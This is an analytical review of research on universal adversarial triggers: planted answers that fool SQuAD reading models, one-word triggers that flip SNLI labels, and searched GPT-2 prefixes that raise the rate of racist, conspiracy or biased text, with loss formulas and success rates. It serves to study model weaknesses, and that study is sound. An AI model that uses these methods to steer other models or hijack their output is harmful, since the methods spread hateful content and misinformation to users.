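Wallace and colleagues also moved the two-model triggers to the end of the paragraph without changing any words. The success rate of the "why" trigger rose from 31.6% to 37.4%, a gain of nine questions. The rate fell from 34.4% to 13.5% for "who", from 39.4% to 13.9% for "when", and from 42.9% to 31.6% for "where". Over all 2,455 questions, it fell from about 37% to about 19%.

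One explanation could be that BiDAF prefers answers near the start of a paragraph. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) found that 3,637 of the 10,570 answers in the development set were in the first sentence, and the proportion in the training set is similar. They also showed that a model can learn to rely on position. When they trained BiDAF only on questions whose answers were in the first sentence, its F1 was 72.9 on other such questions and 4.3 on questions with answers further down.

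They had created that extreme case on purpose. BERT, a stronger model, had almost the same F1 on both kinds of question after ordinary training on all of SQuAD (88.7 and 88.6). Ko and colleagues don't give this comparison for BiDAF with ordinary training.

Jia and Liang's more direct evidence on BiDAF suggests that position alone matters little. The model's F1 was 34.8 with their distracting sentence at the end of the paragraph and 34.3 with a variant of the sentence at the front. The variant also used different fake answers, so the comparison isn't perfect, but a strong preference for the start should have produced a much larger gap.

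The more likely explanation is that the search had fitted the triggers to the front of the paragraph, where text follows them but none comes before. At the end, text comes before the trigger instead of after it, so the LSTMs process it in a context that the search never scored. This doesn't explain why the "why" trigger improved. Repeating the search with the triggers at the end would show how much of the loss of effectiveness comes from the mismatch, but Wallace and colleagues don't report doing this. An attacker who could only add text below an article, for example in a comment, would probably do better to run the search with the trigger there.

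## Why do reading-comprehension models pick the planted answer?

The words around the target answer raise the attack's success rate on BiDAF from about 18% to about 46%. Wallace and colleagues investigated why. The extra words might often appear next to real answers in SQuAD, or they might make the target look like the right type of answer, such as a person for a "who" question. Their exact order might also matter as much as the choice of words.

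### Words that often stand near answers

The "why" trigger contains "because", which often comes before a reason in ordinary English. A model trained on SQuAD could have learned to select whatever follows that word. To test this idea, Wallace and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance. For a word $w$ near an answer and a question type $q$, it is

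$$\text{PMI}(w, q) = \log \frac{p(w, q)}{p(w)\,p(q)}$$

PMI is zero if the word and the question type are unrelated, and positive if they occur together more often than expected by chance. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 words near answers, of which 200 are near answers to "why" questions and 50 are the word "because". Since 2% of the words are near "why" answers, we would expect one "because" there by chance. If the real count is 30, the ratio is 30 and the PMI, which is the natural logarithm of that ratio, is 3.4.

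Wallace and colleagues took the four words before and the four words after each answer and computed their pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the question type. They then looked up the PMI of the words in the triggers they had built on two BiDAF models. In the table, the word with the highest PMI is scored 100, and a word that never occurs in that position is scored 0.

| Question type | Before the target (percentile) | After the target (percentile) |
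|---|---|---|
| Why | why (0), how (0), ; (96.2), known (1.1), because (100), : (5.1) | none |
| Who | through (92.2), how (0), population (24.9), ; (98.0) | : (96.7), who (100, three times) |
| When | ] (94.7), into (97.1), when (94.0), since (99.9) | did (99.4), bani (0), evergreen (0), year (95.5) |
| Where | ; (70.9), into (99.4), where (72.5), : (78.0) | where (100, three times), people (82.4) |

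Of the 30 words, 18 are above the 90th percentile, and several of these make obvious sense. "Since" often precedes a date, and "who" often follows a name. Five of the words never occur near answers of their type, but they still contribute to the triggers' success. When Wallace and colleagues removed tokens from the triggers one at a time, the success rate on BiDAF fell every time. Part of each fall may have come from shifting the other words, but "how" and "evergreen" seem to help for some reason other than association.

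Wallace and colleagues also built triggers from association alone. For each question type, they made 20 triggers by drawing words at random from the ten with the highest PMI, and reported the one with the best average over five models. On BiDAF, the "who" trigger succeeded on 25.5% of questions, compared with 13.8% for the bare answer. The "when" trigger gained only half a percentage point over the bare answer, and the "where" trigger only three points. The "why" trigger never worked, although it began with "because". Across all four types, the success rate was about 24%, much closer to the bare answer's rate than to the full trigger's.

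This was a hard test for association, though. In the failed "why" trigger, "because" stood six words before the target, outside the four-word window in which Wallace and colleagues had measured its PMI. The test also tried only 20 random triggers, while the gradient method scores about 720 candidates in a single pass. The result shows that collecting associated words isn't enough to make a good trigger, but association may still contribute to a trigger's success. Restricting the gradient search to high-PMI words would better show how much.

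### Association is enough in another task

Word association explains much more in natural-language inference, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Wallace and colleagues attacked models trained on SNLI, a standard dataset for this task, by adding one word to the front of the hypothesis. Adding "nobody" made one model label 99.43% of the entailment examples as contradictions.

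Other researchers had already found that words in SNLI's hypotheses give away the label. Patterns like this, which come from how people built a dataset rather than from the task itself, are called artefacts. Wallace and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of every hypothesis word with each label, and their triggers matched the artefacts closely. "Nobody" had the highest PMI with contradiction. All ten listed contradiction triggers and eight of the ten neutral triggers were above the 97th percentile.

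For entailment examples, an attacker could have found effective triggers without the gradient search. Wallace and colleagues put "no", "tv" and "naked", which are among the words with the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the contradiction label, in front of entailment hypotheses. The same model's accuracy on these examples fell from 89.46% to 2.26%, 1.45% and 3.77%, respectively. On SQuAD, adding words chosen by PMI to the planted answer worked barely better than the planted answer alone.

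Entailment is the exception within SNLI. Only five of the ten entailment triggers were above the 95th percentile, and triggers were largely unable to turn other labels into entailment. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models lean towards entailment when the premise and hypothesis share many words. One fixed word can't increase the overlap for every pair of sentences. The SQuAD triggers have the same limitation, since the only word they can repeat from every question is the question word.

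### Matching the type of question

Wallace and colleagues reduced every question in SQuAD's development set to its question word, so that "when was the battle?" became "when?", and applied the triggers again. The attack on BiDAF succeeded on 100% of "who", "when" and "where" questions and on 96.0% of "why" questions, so the trigger works without the rest of the question. They concluded that the model is strongly biased towards the target because it appears to fit the question type.

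The near-perfect rates on one-word questions overstate BiDAF's weakness. If the question about a paragraph on Tesla is only "Who?", even a person can't tell who is meant, so no answer is clearly right. The two-model "who" trigger also contains the word "who" three times, which makes it a strong match for a question with no other words. Wallace and colleagues don't report how often BiDAF picks the target answer for one-word questions when the rest of the trigger is removed, which would help separate the effect of the answer's type from the effect of repeating the question word.

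With full questions, the same triggers failed more than half the time. Only the question had changed, so its other words must often have led BiDAF to pick an answer from the original paragraph. In many other cases, those words were not enough to outweigh a planted answer of the right type with the right words around it.

Wallace and colleagues cite *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2018) for the claim that predictions often stay the same when only the question word remains. The study's figures support a weaker version of this claim. Sugawara and colleagues gave BiDAF only the first few words of each SQuAD question.

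| Part of the question | Exactly right | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole question | 67.9% | 77.2 |
| First four words | 30.7% | 44.6 |
| First two words | 14.0% | 25.0 |
| First word | 7.0% | 14.9 |

Given only the first word of the question, BiDAF still found about a tenth of the answers that it got exactly right with the whole question. The share may be higher for "who", "when" and "where" questions, because many SQuAD questions start with words like "what" or "in", which reveal little about the type of answer. Sugawara and colleagues give the example of a question that starts with "When" and asks about hackers breaking into Sony Pictures' e-mail. The paragraph contains only one date, November 2014, so BiDAF could answer correctly from "When" alone.

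Sugawara and colleagues examined 30 easier and 30 harder SQuAD questions by hand and found a single candidate answer for only seven of the easier questions and three of the harder ones. When there are several candidates, a model needs another way to choose, and matching words with the question often works. For 76.3% of SQuAD questions, the answer is in the sentence that shares the most words with the question. BiDAF's F1 was 80.6 on these questions and 66.4 on the others. A trigger adds another candidate of the right type to every paragraph, but it can't match the particular words of each question.

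A model is more likely to pick a planted answer if it gives too little weight to important words in the question. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) measured this weight in a SQuAD reader more accurate than BiDAF. It used integrated gradients, a method that moves gradually from an empty question to the real one and divides the change in the answer's probability among the question's words. Important words often received little or no credit. For example, "Super" received little credit in a question about whom Kubiak replaced after Super Bowl XXIV, and adding a sentence about who replaced whom after "Champ Bowl XXV" changed the model's answer.

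They then analysed 1,000 of Jia and Liang's AddSent attacks on questions that the model had originally answered correctly. When the added sentence lacked a noun or adjective that the model relied on, 37% of attacks succeeded, compared with 60% in the remaining cases. Because a universal trigger contains hardly any of a question's nouns and adjectives, it should work best on questions where the model gives them little weight. That would explain why the same trigger works on one "who" question and fails on another, but Wallace and colleagues didn't compare the questions where a trigger worked with those where it failed.

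### The order of the words

To test whether word order mattered as well as word choice, Wallace and colleagues kept the target answer intact and shuffled the words around it ten times for each of the two-model triggers.

| Question type | Average of ten shuffles | Best shuffle | Original order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 1.7% | 6.5% | 31.6% |
| Who | 27.8% | 30.7% | 34.4% |
| When | 21.2% | 38.0% | 39.4% |
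| Where | 34.8% | 40.8% | 42.9% |

Every trigger did worse on average when shuffled, but the best shuffles for "who", "when" and "where" questions worked almost as well as the originals. For these question types, the search had found one of several good orders. The "why" trigger lost nearly all of its effect.

Some of this difference comes from how many ways each trigger can be reordered. The "who" and "where" triggers each contain the same word three times after the target. If words stay on their own side of the target, each of these triggers has only 96 distinct orders, and many of them resemble the original. The "why" trigger has six different words and 720 possible orders, so ten shuffles could easily have missed the good ones.

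Even so, the "why" result counts against a simple explanation based on "because". In ten random orders of six words, "because" would almost certainly have come within two words of the target at least once, yet the best shuffle reached only 6.5%. Every shuffle contained the question word "why", so repeating it can't be the whole explanation either. Since BiDAF's LSTM layers process each word in context, the effect of "because" probably depends on how all the words are arranged.

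### Keywords and ignored names

Triggers show which added words can mislead a model. In *TASA*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2022) instead changed the original paragraph to see which words a model needs. They tested BiDAF and BERT, which later SQuAD models often built on. In each paragraph, they edited only the sentence containing the answer and left the answer itself unchanged.

They divided the words that this sentence shared with the question into names, content words (such as nouns, verbs and adjectives that aren't part of a name) and function words (such as "the" and "in"). They either removed one group or kept only that group and the answer. For example, if the question is which city the Moscone Center is in, keeping only the shared name reduces the answer sentence to "Moscone Center San Francisco". The table gives the change in exact-match score from the original text, on which BERT scored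 80.9% and BiDAF scored 65.7%.

| Change to the answer sentence | BERT | BiDAF |
|---|---|---|
| Remove shared names | −5.4 | −4.8 |
| Keep only shared names | −23.4 | −26.8 |
| Remove shared content words | −18.6 | −24.4 |
| Keep only shared content words | −5.3 | +0.9 |
| Keep only shared content words, in the best shuffled order | +4.1 | +10.7 |

Removing the shared names lowered both models' scores by only about five points. They could usually still find the answer when the sentence no longer named the person or place in the question. Removing the shared content words lowered scores three to five times as much. Cao and colleagues concluded that the models mainly match keywords and often ignore how those keywords relate to the names around them.

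Both models scored higher on a few shuffled keywords than on the original sentence, but the test probably exaggerates the effect. The shuffled scores are the best from several word orders. A sentence cut to a few words also has fewer wrong places for the answer to start or end, and exact match penalizes wrong boundaries heavily.

Word order seems to matter much less here than it did for the "why" trigger, probably because these keywords come from the question itself and point to the answer in any order. A universal trigger has no such keywords, so it depends more on how its words are arranged.

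*TASA* exploits both weaknesses with its Twin Answer Sentences Attack. The attack replaces keywords in the answer sentence with synonyms, for example "looked into" for "investigated", so that the sentence matches the question less well. It then ends the paragraph with a new sentence that keeps the original keywords but changes the names and contains a false answer. At each step, a beam search keeps the edits that most reduce the probability of the right answer. The attack needs the model's answer probabilities but not its parameters, and it builds a new pair of sentences for every question.

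On SQuAD, the attack cut BERT's exact-match score from 80.91% to 40.06%. SpanBERT, a larger and more accurate model, fell from 88.25% to 54.18%. Each part of the attack also worked on its own, lowering BERT's score to 59.63% with only the added sentence and 54.13% with only the synonyms. Under the full attack, BERT's F1 on the right answers fell by 37.4 points, and its answers had an average F1 overlap of 39.19 with the planted ones. These similar figures suggest that when the attack made BERT miss a right answer, it usually gave the planted one instead.

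The fall in performance somewhat overstates the models' mistakes, because the edits can make a question harder for people too. When 63 annotators checked a sample of the attacked paragraphs, they judged that the right answer had survived in only 79.1% of them. However, annotators put the figure at only 85.9% for a rival attack that leaves the original text untouched, so some of the apparent damage was probably annotator error.

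### Do newer models take the same shortcuts?

More recent studies measure models' reliance on these shortcuts directly, without triggers. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, tested ten models trained on SQuAD, including some of the most downloaded on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. For each shortcut, they divided the validation questions into those the shortcut could solve and those it couldn't, then calculated how much lower each model's accuracy was on the second group.

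Accuracy was 4.1% to 11.6% lower, in relative terms, when the answer wasn't close to words from the question. It was 1.1% to 3.7% lower when picking the first entity of the right type, such as a name, wouldn't work, and 0.2% to 3.6% lower when matching rare words wouldn't work. The base-size BERT model relied most on the first two shortcuts, and the large models generally relied on shortcuts less.

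These effects are fairly small, and much smaller than the damage from *TASA*. The two results are compatible because Štefánik and colleagues used ordinary questions, where few paragraphs contain a false answer designed to look right. A model can depend only slightly on a shortcut in normal use and still fail often when an attacker makes the shortcut lead to the wrong answer.

General-purpose language models write their answers instead of selecting a span, but many also find information more easily when it shares words with the question. *NoLiMa*, a 2025 benchmark by Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, hides one relevant sentence in a text and asks a question that shares few words with it. For example, the sentence mentions that Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question is which character can't eat brandade, a fish dish. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts but 69.7% on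 long ones. Modarressi and colleagues think that the attention mechanism, which lets a model draw on earlier parts of the text, has more trouble finding the relevant sentence without matching words.

Small models still had this problem in late 2026. In the November paper *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs*, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on NoLiMa fell from 36.7% with 4,000 tokens of text to 17.2% with 32,000. Qwen3-4B's fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. Both models scored above 75% on a more conventional question-answering task with 32,000 tokens. The tasks differ in more than word overlap, so the gap doesn't measure the shortcut alone.

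The strongest models in a related test did much better. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) adapted NoLiMa so that models had to cite the lines that supported their answers, in texts of up to a million characters. In one version, the text contained the fact about the character and a second line that made the missing link explicit. GPT-5 cited the first line 95.1% of the time and the second 98.6% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash cited each more than 99% of the time. GPT-4o cited them 71.3% and 20.9% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 64.6% and 21.4%. A model that already knows what is in brandade doesn't need the second line, so these two models' low figures for it may partly reflect prior knowledge. The figures for the first line are better evidence of a difference in reading, because no model could already know a fact about an invented character.

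Text that resembles the question can still distract a model even when the right passage is present. *UNREAL* (2026) used NoLiMa to compare irrelevant passages that a search system had retrieved for the question with irrelevant passages chosen at random. The retrieved passages lowered the score more than the same number of random ones, and the gap grew with the number of passages.

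## How does a prefix push a text generator toward a set of offensive texts?

Wallace and colleagues searched for a prefix that makes a set of racist texts more probable under GPT-2, because putting a phrase in the trigger would not make the model output it.

### A loss over a set of texts

The probability that GPT-2 gives a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so the negative logarithm is a sum over the tokens. For a trigger $z$, a user's input $x$ and a text $y$ from the target set $Y$, the ordinary loss is

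$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim Y,\; x \sim D}\Big[-\sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \log p(y_i \mid z, x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})\Big]$$

Suppose a target text has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.01, 0.2 and 0.5. Its loss is 4.61 + 1.61 + 0.69 = 6.91. A trigger that raised the first probability to 0.1 would cut the loss to 4.61, while one that made the third token certain would cut it only to 6.21. The search therefore lowers the loss most by raising the probability of tokens that GPT-2 rates as very unlikely.

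In this calculation, the model receives the target text's real earlier tokens at every step, whereas during generation it receives the tokens it has already written. A trigger can therefore make every target text more probable without GPT-2 ever writing one of them. Wallace and colleagues accepted this because they wanted similar content, not any particular sentence.

Nobody can list every racist text or every possible user input, so Wallace and colleagues first used racist tweets as the target set and non-racist tweets as the user inputs. They then simplified the setup by replacing the racist tweets with about thirty racist statements they wrote themselves, with an average length of ten. They also left out the user input, so that each statement came directly after the trigger. They say the results were similar but give no figures for the comparison.

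With these changes, preparing the attack takes little computing power. Wallace and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single consumer graphics card, and most took a few minutes, according to the notes that accompany their code.

Leaving out the user's input $x$ also removes the averaging over inputs that makes a trigger universal. The average then covers only the target texts, so the search doesn't select for triggers that still work when a user's text follows them. A trigger may well still work in that case, since it stays in GPT-2's context while the model writes, but measuring how often requires a test with user inputs.

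### The printed formula

Wallace and colleagues describe their aim as maximizing the likelihood of the racist texts. However, the formula they print minimizes a sum of $\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of each target token, rather than a sum of $-\log p$. Both quantities fall as $p$ rises, but at very different rates:

| Probability of the token | Slope of $-\log p$ | Slope of $\log(1-p)$ |
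|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −100 | −1.01 |
| 0.9 | −1.11 | −10 |

The ordinary loss is steepest for improbable tokens. The printed loss is steepest for tokens that GPT-2 already expects.

The gradient reaches the trigger through the softmax, which changes the slopes but leaves the ordinary loss steepest for improbable tokens and the printed loss steepest for probable ones. The slope of $p$ with respect to the token's own score, before the softmax, is $p(1-p)$. Multiplying by this gives a slope of $-(1-p)$ for the ordinary loss and $-p$ for the printed one. At $p = 0.01$, these are −0.99 and −0.01, and at $p = 0.9$ they are −0.1 and −0.9. At the start of a search, most words of a racist statement are improbable after a neutral trigger such as "a a a a a a", so under the printed loss they would hardly affect the choice of replacements.

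The two losses can also disagree about which trigger is better. Take a target text of two tokens and two candidate triggers:

| Trigger | Token probabilities | Probability of the text | Sum of $-\log p$ | Sum of $\log(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.999 and 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.61 | −6.92 |
| B | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.39 | −1.39 |

Trigger B makes the text 25 times as probable as trigger A does, and its ordinary loss is lower. The printed loss is lower for A because $\log(1-p)$ falls without limit as $p$ approaches one, so a single near-certain token can outweigh all the others.

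The search probably used the ordinary loss. The published code runs GPT-2 through Hugging Face's software library, whose built-in loss for the model is ordinary cross-entropy. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation*, adapted the method to social bias and wrote their objective with the ordinary $\log p$. Their code, *controllable nlg biases*, extends the 2019 code. However, Heidenreich and Williams (2021), in *The Earth Is Flat and the Sun Is Not a Star*, reproduced the printed version of the loss when they repeated the attack on other topics.

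### The test on GPT-2

Wallace and colleagues built a six-token trigger against the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. It is mostly word fragments and words run together, but it ends with the name of a racial group. They then generated 100 samples using top-k sampling (k=10) and sorted them by hand into four categories.

| Label | Meaning | Printed share |
|---|---|---|
| Racist | Racial and offensive | 63% |
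| Racial | Racial but not offensive | 20% |
| Offensive | Offensive but not racist | 25% |
| Other | Neither | 2% |

The paper's main text reports that 63% of the samples from this test contained an explicitly racist statement and 98% were racial, offensive or both. When Wallace and colleagues used only the group's name as the prompt, 2 of 100 samples contained explicit racism. GPT-2 still produced egregious text when they replaced the name with those of other groups.

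With 100 samples in each condition, chance alone can't explain the gap between 63% and 2%. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 53% to 72% and from about 1% to 7%. The trigger has an effect that the group's name alone does not.

The four printed shares add up to 110%, although each sample should have had one label. The main text also gives the 63%, and its 98% matches the 2% in the last category, so the error doesn't affect those two headline figures, and the other two shares should add up to 35% rather than 45%. Most likely, the 25% should be 15%, though the 20% could instead be a misprint for 10%. The corresponding shares for a larger GPT-2 model add up to 100%.

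The 98% figure is less informative than it looks because it includes samples that only discuss race, and a prompt that ends with a racial group's name will often lead to text about race. Without those samples, the share of offensive samples is 78% or 88%, depending on which number is the misprint. Wallace and colleagues also don't report how many samples generated from the group's name alone were racial or offensive, so the 98%, unlike the 63%, has no baseline.

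The baseline shows that the group's name needs other tokens in front of it, but not that they have to be the ones the search found. Testing random tokens before the same name would have settled that. Testing a readable hostile prompt of the same length would have shown whether the search achieves anything a person couldn't do by hand.

### Who decides what is offensive?

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that judging whether a statement is racist or offensive is highly subjective. They labelled the samples themselves, knowing what the trigger was for, and don't report how many people judged each sample or how often they agreed. Some of the printed examples could have gone into another category. One sample labelled "racist" is a garbled, invented news report about Donald Trump and Black voters.

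Later studies used outside annotators and measured their agreement with kappa, which is zero when people agree only as often as chance predicts and one when they always agree. Sheng and colleagues had three people judge how each of 2,400 generated texts would affect society's view of the person described. The average kappa was 0.40 with all six answers included and 0.53 with only "negative", "no impact" and "positive" included. In *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers* (Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues, 2022), three people judged whether each reply to a 2019-style trigger was toxic, and their kappa was 0.53.

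Agreement between the annotators was moderate, so a different group might easily have put the share of explicitly racist samples several points above or below 63%. Only much larger disagreements would close the gap with the 2% baseline, although blind labelling would have made the comparison more reliable.

### When a user's text follows the trigger

All 100 samples came from the trigger alone, without user text. To support the claim that the trigger makes GPT-2 produce racist text whatever the user writes, Wallace and colleagues printed two samples in which a few words of user text followed the trigger. One of these inputs begins with "my mother". They also invited readers to try their own inputs in an online demonstration. The two samples show that the attack can work when user text follows the trigger, but not how often it does. The search for the trigger had also left out user inputs,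 so the GPT-2 experiment didn't measure whether the trigger was universal.

Mehrabi and colleagues tested similar triggers in conversations. They used DialoGPT, a chatbot based on GPT-2, to generate 100 conversations of ten turns each between an attacker and a defender. Half began with a sentence about a neutral topic, and half with a sentence from Reddit, where the topics were more sensitive. On the third turn, the attacker sent the trigger. Human raters judged about 20% of the defender's replies to be toxic. Automatic measurements showed that attacks could succeed on neutral topics as well as sensitive ones.

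The 20% isn't directly comparable with the 63% because the model and triggers were different and the raters were looking for toxicity rather than racism. The raters also didn't judge conversations without an attack, so some of the replies might have been toxic anyway. Still, the result suggests that a success rate measured on the trigger alone is a poor guide to what happens when the model has other text to respond to.

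Sheng and colleagues dealt with the problem by including the text that would follow the trigger in their search objective, then tested the triggers with such text in place. Their prompts were short and used a limited set of patterns, such as a mention of a person followed by "was described as", so the triggers were universal only across inputs of that kind.

### Topic and stance

Heidenreich and Williams wanted to know how easily the method works for other content, and whether a trigger can also determine which side of an argument GPT-2 takes. They kept the 2019 search settings and chose four positions: the Earth is flat, vaccines are safe, human-caused climate change is real, and PizzaGate, a debunked conspiracy theory, is real.

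For each position, the researchers made three target sets, called seeds: one of supporting statements, one of opposing statements and one that mixed the two. They condensed sources on each side into ten short statements. For the flat Earth, one supporting statement was "your senses are proof the world is flat", and one opposing statement was "we live in a heliocentric solar system".

They built 50 triggers for each seed and generated 20 samples from each trigger, again with no user input, for a total of 600 triggers and 12,000 samples. They labelled each sample as on or off topic, then labelled the on-topic samples as supporting, opposing or other. To avoid helping attackers, they published example triggers only for the flat Earth topic. The table gives the average share of on-topic samples over each seed's 50 triggers, with the best trigger's share in brackets.

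| Topic | Supporting seed | Mixed seed | Opposing seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat Earth | 17% (75%) | 19% (70%) | 6% (55%) |
| Vaccination | 88% (100%) | 83% (100%) | 85% (100%) |
| PizzaGate | 17% (50%) | 50% (95%) | 39% (90%) |
| Climate change | 85% (100%) | 86% (100%) | 73% (100%) |

For vaccination and climate change, a typical trigger worked most of the time, and every seed produced at least one trigger that worked on all 20 samples. The other two topics were much harder on average, but an attacker needs only one good trigger and can keep searching until they find one.

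The top score among 50 triggers probably overstates that trigger's true success rate somewhat, because luck helps decide which one comes first. But luck can't account for most of the difference. If every supporting flat-Earth trigger had a true success rate of 17%, the highest score among the 50 would usually be about 35% or 40% on 20 samples, not 75%. Some triggers must therefore have been far better than others from the same seed. The 2019 study reported detailed results for only one GPT-2 trigger, so its 63% may not be typical of what the search produces.

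The published flat-Earth examples suggest that triggers control the topic through their recognizable words, with GPT-2 writing about what those words have in common. One trigger that worked includes "theories", "earth" and "spherical", and GPT-2 continued with statements about the Earth's shape. One that failed includes "Earth" and "relativity", and GPT-2 continued with gravity and Einstein. Heidenreich and Williams don't report how often an ordinary prompt, such as a plain sentence about the Earth's shape, would have led to on-topic text, so it is unclear how much better the searched triggers are than a prompt anyone could write.

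Stance was much harder to control. GPT-2 tended to generate text supporting the view that people are causing climate change, even when the trigger came from statements opposing that view. It also tended to generate text against vaccines, even when the trigger came from statements that vaccines were safe. Searching for triggers that would produce the opposite stance at most weakened these tendencies. The best trigger for producing text that supported the view that people are causing climate change actually came from statements against it.

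For the flat Earth and PizzaGate, changing the seed shifted the average stance in the intended direction, but there were few on-topic samples from which to judge this. For example, an average of only 6% of the opposing flat-Earth seed's 1,000 samples, or about 60, were on topic.

Heidenreich and Williams suggest that GPT-2 may have learned separate bodies of text about the fringe topics, in which believers and sceptics use different language. That would make it easier to steer the model toward one side with a few tokens. For vaccination and climate change, the leaning GPT-2 learned in training seems to have outweighed the seed.

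The loss probably adds to the difficulty. Consider the target "vaccines are safe". If a trigger raises the probability of "vaccines" from 0.0001 to 0.01, the loss falls by 4.6. If it doubles the probability of "safe" after "vaccines are", the loss falls by only 0.7. The search can therefore reduce the loss much more by making the topic more probable than by making the intended stance more probable. Raising the probability of "vaccines" also lowers the loss on "vaccines are dangerous" by just as much, because that text starts with the same word, and the objective doesn't penalize this.

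A text can also stay on topic but contradict itself from one sentence to the next, and so fail to hold a stance. One flat-Earth sample describes the Earth as a flat, rectangular sphere and then says it was spherical. Heidenreich and Williams classified such texts as "other", so the texts counted as successes for topic but not for stance.

A blog post from OpenAI's Scholars programme, *universal adversarial triggers* (2020), reports a similar lack of precision in a search that also left out user inputs. Triggers built to produce racist and sexist text often led to homophobic or ableist text instead. The post gives no rates, but the pattern suggests that a trigger can make GPT-2 produce hostile text without fully controlling whom that text targets. Triggers for vaccines and Brexit also existed, but they were slightly less potent than the hateful ones.

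### Triggers that increase or reduce bias

Sheng and colleagues changed the objective to penalize unwanted content as well as reward desired content. They wanted to control regard, which is how a text affects society's view of a group. Regard differs from positive or negative sentiment because a sentence can describe a happy event and still present a person badly.

Let $F(r, d)$ be the total log-probability of texts with regard $r$ when they follow the trigger and a prompt about group $d$. To make GPT-2 more negative about group 1 and more positive about group 2, the search maximizes

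$$\alpha\,[F(\text{neg}, 1) + F(\text{pos}, 2)] - \beta\,[F(\text{pos}, 1) + F(\text{neg}, 2)]$$

The first bracket rewards the intended combinations, and the second penalizes the reverse. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can both be 1. Preliminary results suggested that the penalty strengthened the intended associations. The penalty also addresses the weakness in the vaccine example, because a trigger that only raises the probability of a word found in both kinds of text gains as much in the first bracket as it loses in the second.

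To reduce bias, the search instead rewards neutral and positive texts about both groups and penalizes negative ones. The target set contains 117 negative, 93 neutral and 92 positive texts.

Sheng and colleagues tested the smallest GPT-2 on three pairs of groups: men and women, Black and White people, and gay and straight people. For each group, they generated 1,000 samples without a trigger and 1,000 with each kind of trigger, then used automatic classifiers to label the regard each sample showed for the group. The bias-reducing triggers narrowed the gap in negative texts between the groups in all three pairs. The other triggers could widen the gap or reverse it. The classifier was right only 80% of the time on its test set, but human labels on a subset of the samples showed similar trends.

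The same method worked on DialoGPT when the prompts were questions about people with typically Black or White names, such as "What was Molly known for?" The regard score is higher for more positive replies. Without a trigger, it averaged 0.30 for Black names and 0.37 for White names. With one bias-reducing trigger in front of every question, the averages were 0.53 and 0.52. The search for the trigger used only 16 of the 40 names, and scores for the other 24 improved about as much, though the questions still followed fixed patterns.

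These triggers may control regard mainly by changing the subject. The search objective rewards the desired attitude and penalizes the opposite one, but the search often found triggers that led to a topic associated with the desired attitude. One trigger that made GPT-2 more negative about Black people also made it write more about international relations when describing either Black or White people. It used "terrorist" and "criminal" more for Black people and "diplomat" more for White people. A bias-reducing trigger led to text about photography and nature, where insults are less likely. The trigger for DialoGPT began with "MIT", and in one printed example the chatbot described the person as a professor at MIT.

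Triggers induced negative text about White people less easily than about Black people, and Sheng and colleagues suggest that differences like this partly reflect the biases GPT-2 already had. That agrees with the results on climate change and vaccination, where a trigger worked best in the direction the model already favoured.

### Why do nonsense tokens work?

Most triggers mean little to a person, yet they change the topic and tone of GPT-2's output. Heidenreich and Williams listed the cause as an open question and asked whether it lies in the data, the model or both.

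Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) proposed a geometric explanation in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*. A model represents texts as lists of numbers, which define points in a space where texts with similar meanings tend to lie close together. They suggest that the search finds tokens whose combined representation lies in the same region as the target texts. The model would then respond to the trigger much as it would to a meaningful racist sentence, although a person sees only nonsense.

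They first experimented on OPT-350M, an open model from Meta, using the GPT-2 trigger that Wallace and colleagues had published. They started by removing words from the front of the trigger and generating ten sentences with each shortened version. Racist output became less frequent as they removed more words, and the group's name alone did not produce it.

They then tried all 24 possible orders of the trigger's four words. Five of the six orders that end with the group's name produced coherent racist text, as did one of the other 18.

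They also replaced the trigger's final word. The names of other racial or religious groups led to racist text about those groups, and nationalities consistently led to offensive text, even though the original target set didn't include them. Words from the target set had no consistent effect. Of 100 random English words, only five led to problematic output. The nonsense words therefore seem to make the text hostile, and the last word seems to determine whom it attacks. This was one trigger on one model, as Subhash and colleagues point out, and the samples were small.

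They measured distances on GPT-2 itself, in the 117-million-parameter version. They compared ten groups of texts:

- the trigger and three variants with other group names
- the target texts from the search
- racist texts that had played no part in it
- seven groups of sentences written by ChatGPT, including random sentences, positive ones about four racial or religious groups, and sentences about climate change and Donald Trump

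For each text, the researchers averaged the token representations from GPT-2's final layer, each a list of 768 numbers. They then used UMAP, which shortens such lists while trying to keep similar items close together. In three dimensions, the triggers formed a tight cluster with both kinds of racist text, apart from the other groups. The researchers repeated the analysis with other settings and with up to 250 dimensions. On average, the triggers remained closest to the racist texts by four measures of distance.

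The positive sentences mention the same groups as the triggers, so a shared group name can't be the only reason the triggers lie close to the racist texts. But the racist texts may also differ from ChatGPT's sentences in length, grammar and punctuation, and the analysis doesn't separate these features from meaning.

Subhash and colleagues also tested a flat-Earth trigger from the 2021 study and an anti-vaccination trigger of their own. Both lay close to their target texts, but also close to texts that took the opposite side. Some of the text GPT-2 wrote after these triggers also supported vaccination or rejected the flat Earth. This fits the trouble Heidenreich and Williams had with stance. A position in this space seems to capture a text's topic better than its stance.

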